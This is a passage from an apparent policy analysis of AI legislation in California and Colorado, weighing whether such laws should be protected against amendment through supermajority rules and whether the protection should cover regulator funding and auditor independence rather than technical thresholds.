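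| Two-thirds rule for amendments | Groups that want stronger rules later | Before passage | California children's measure | Weak: the measure never became law |

### When a law should be hard to change

The case for protecting a law from pressure is that companies will still be trying to change it after most of its supporters have moved on. A law that is easy to change will therefore drift towards what the companies want, even if public opinion stays the same. Requiring a two-thirds vote for amendments, guaranteeing funding or setting an early start date can partly offset this. These protections also reduce the incentive to pay for a crowd, because a week of angry emails can do little to change a law that takes 54 Assembly votes to amend.

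But the same protections would also block people whose objections are right. Open-source developers had a good point about SB 1047's fine-tuning clauses, and pressure helped get those clauses rewritten. If the Colorado law was unworkable, employers and job applicants were better off because legislators could change it. A two-thirds rule could also block supporters of stronger safety laws, as critics of the children's measure feared.

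AI also changes faster than most things legislatures regulate, and so do informed opinions about it. The California committee's analysis of SB 813 quotes Anthropic as saying in 2024 that outside testing would probably become a legal requirement but that nobody yet knew what standards would work. By June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive wanted the government to be able to block the release of models that failed safety tests. If California had passed a law in 2024 that reflected the cautious view and could be changed only by a two-thirds vote of both houses, it would have needed that majority to act on the later view.

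The regulator's funding and the auditors' independence are the features most worth protecting. Companies with a fair complaint about a definition can ask for a better one, and cutting the regulator's funding or choosing a friendlier auditor wouldn't fix the definition. Thresholds and technical definitions are poor candidates for protection, because even careful drafters will get some of them wrong and the rest will go out of date.
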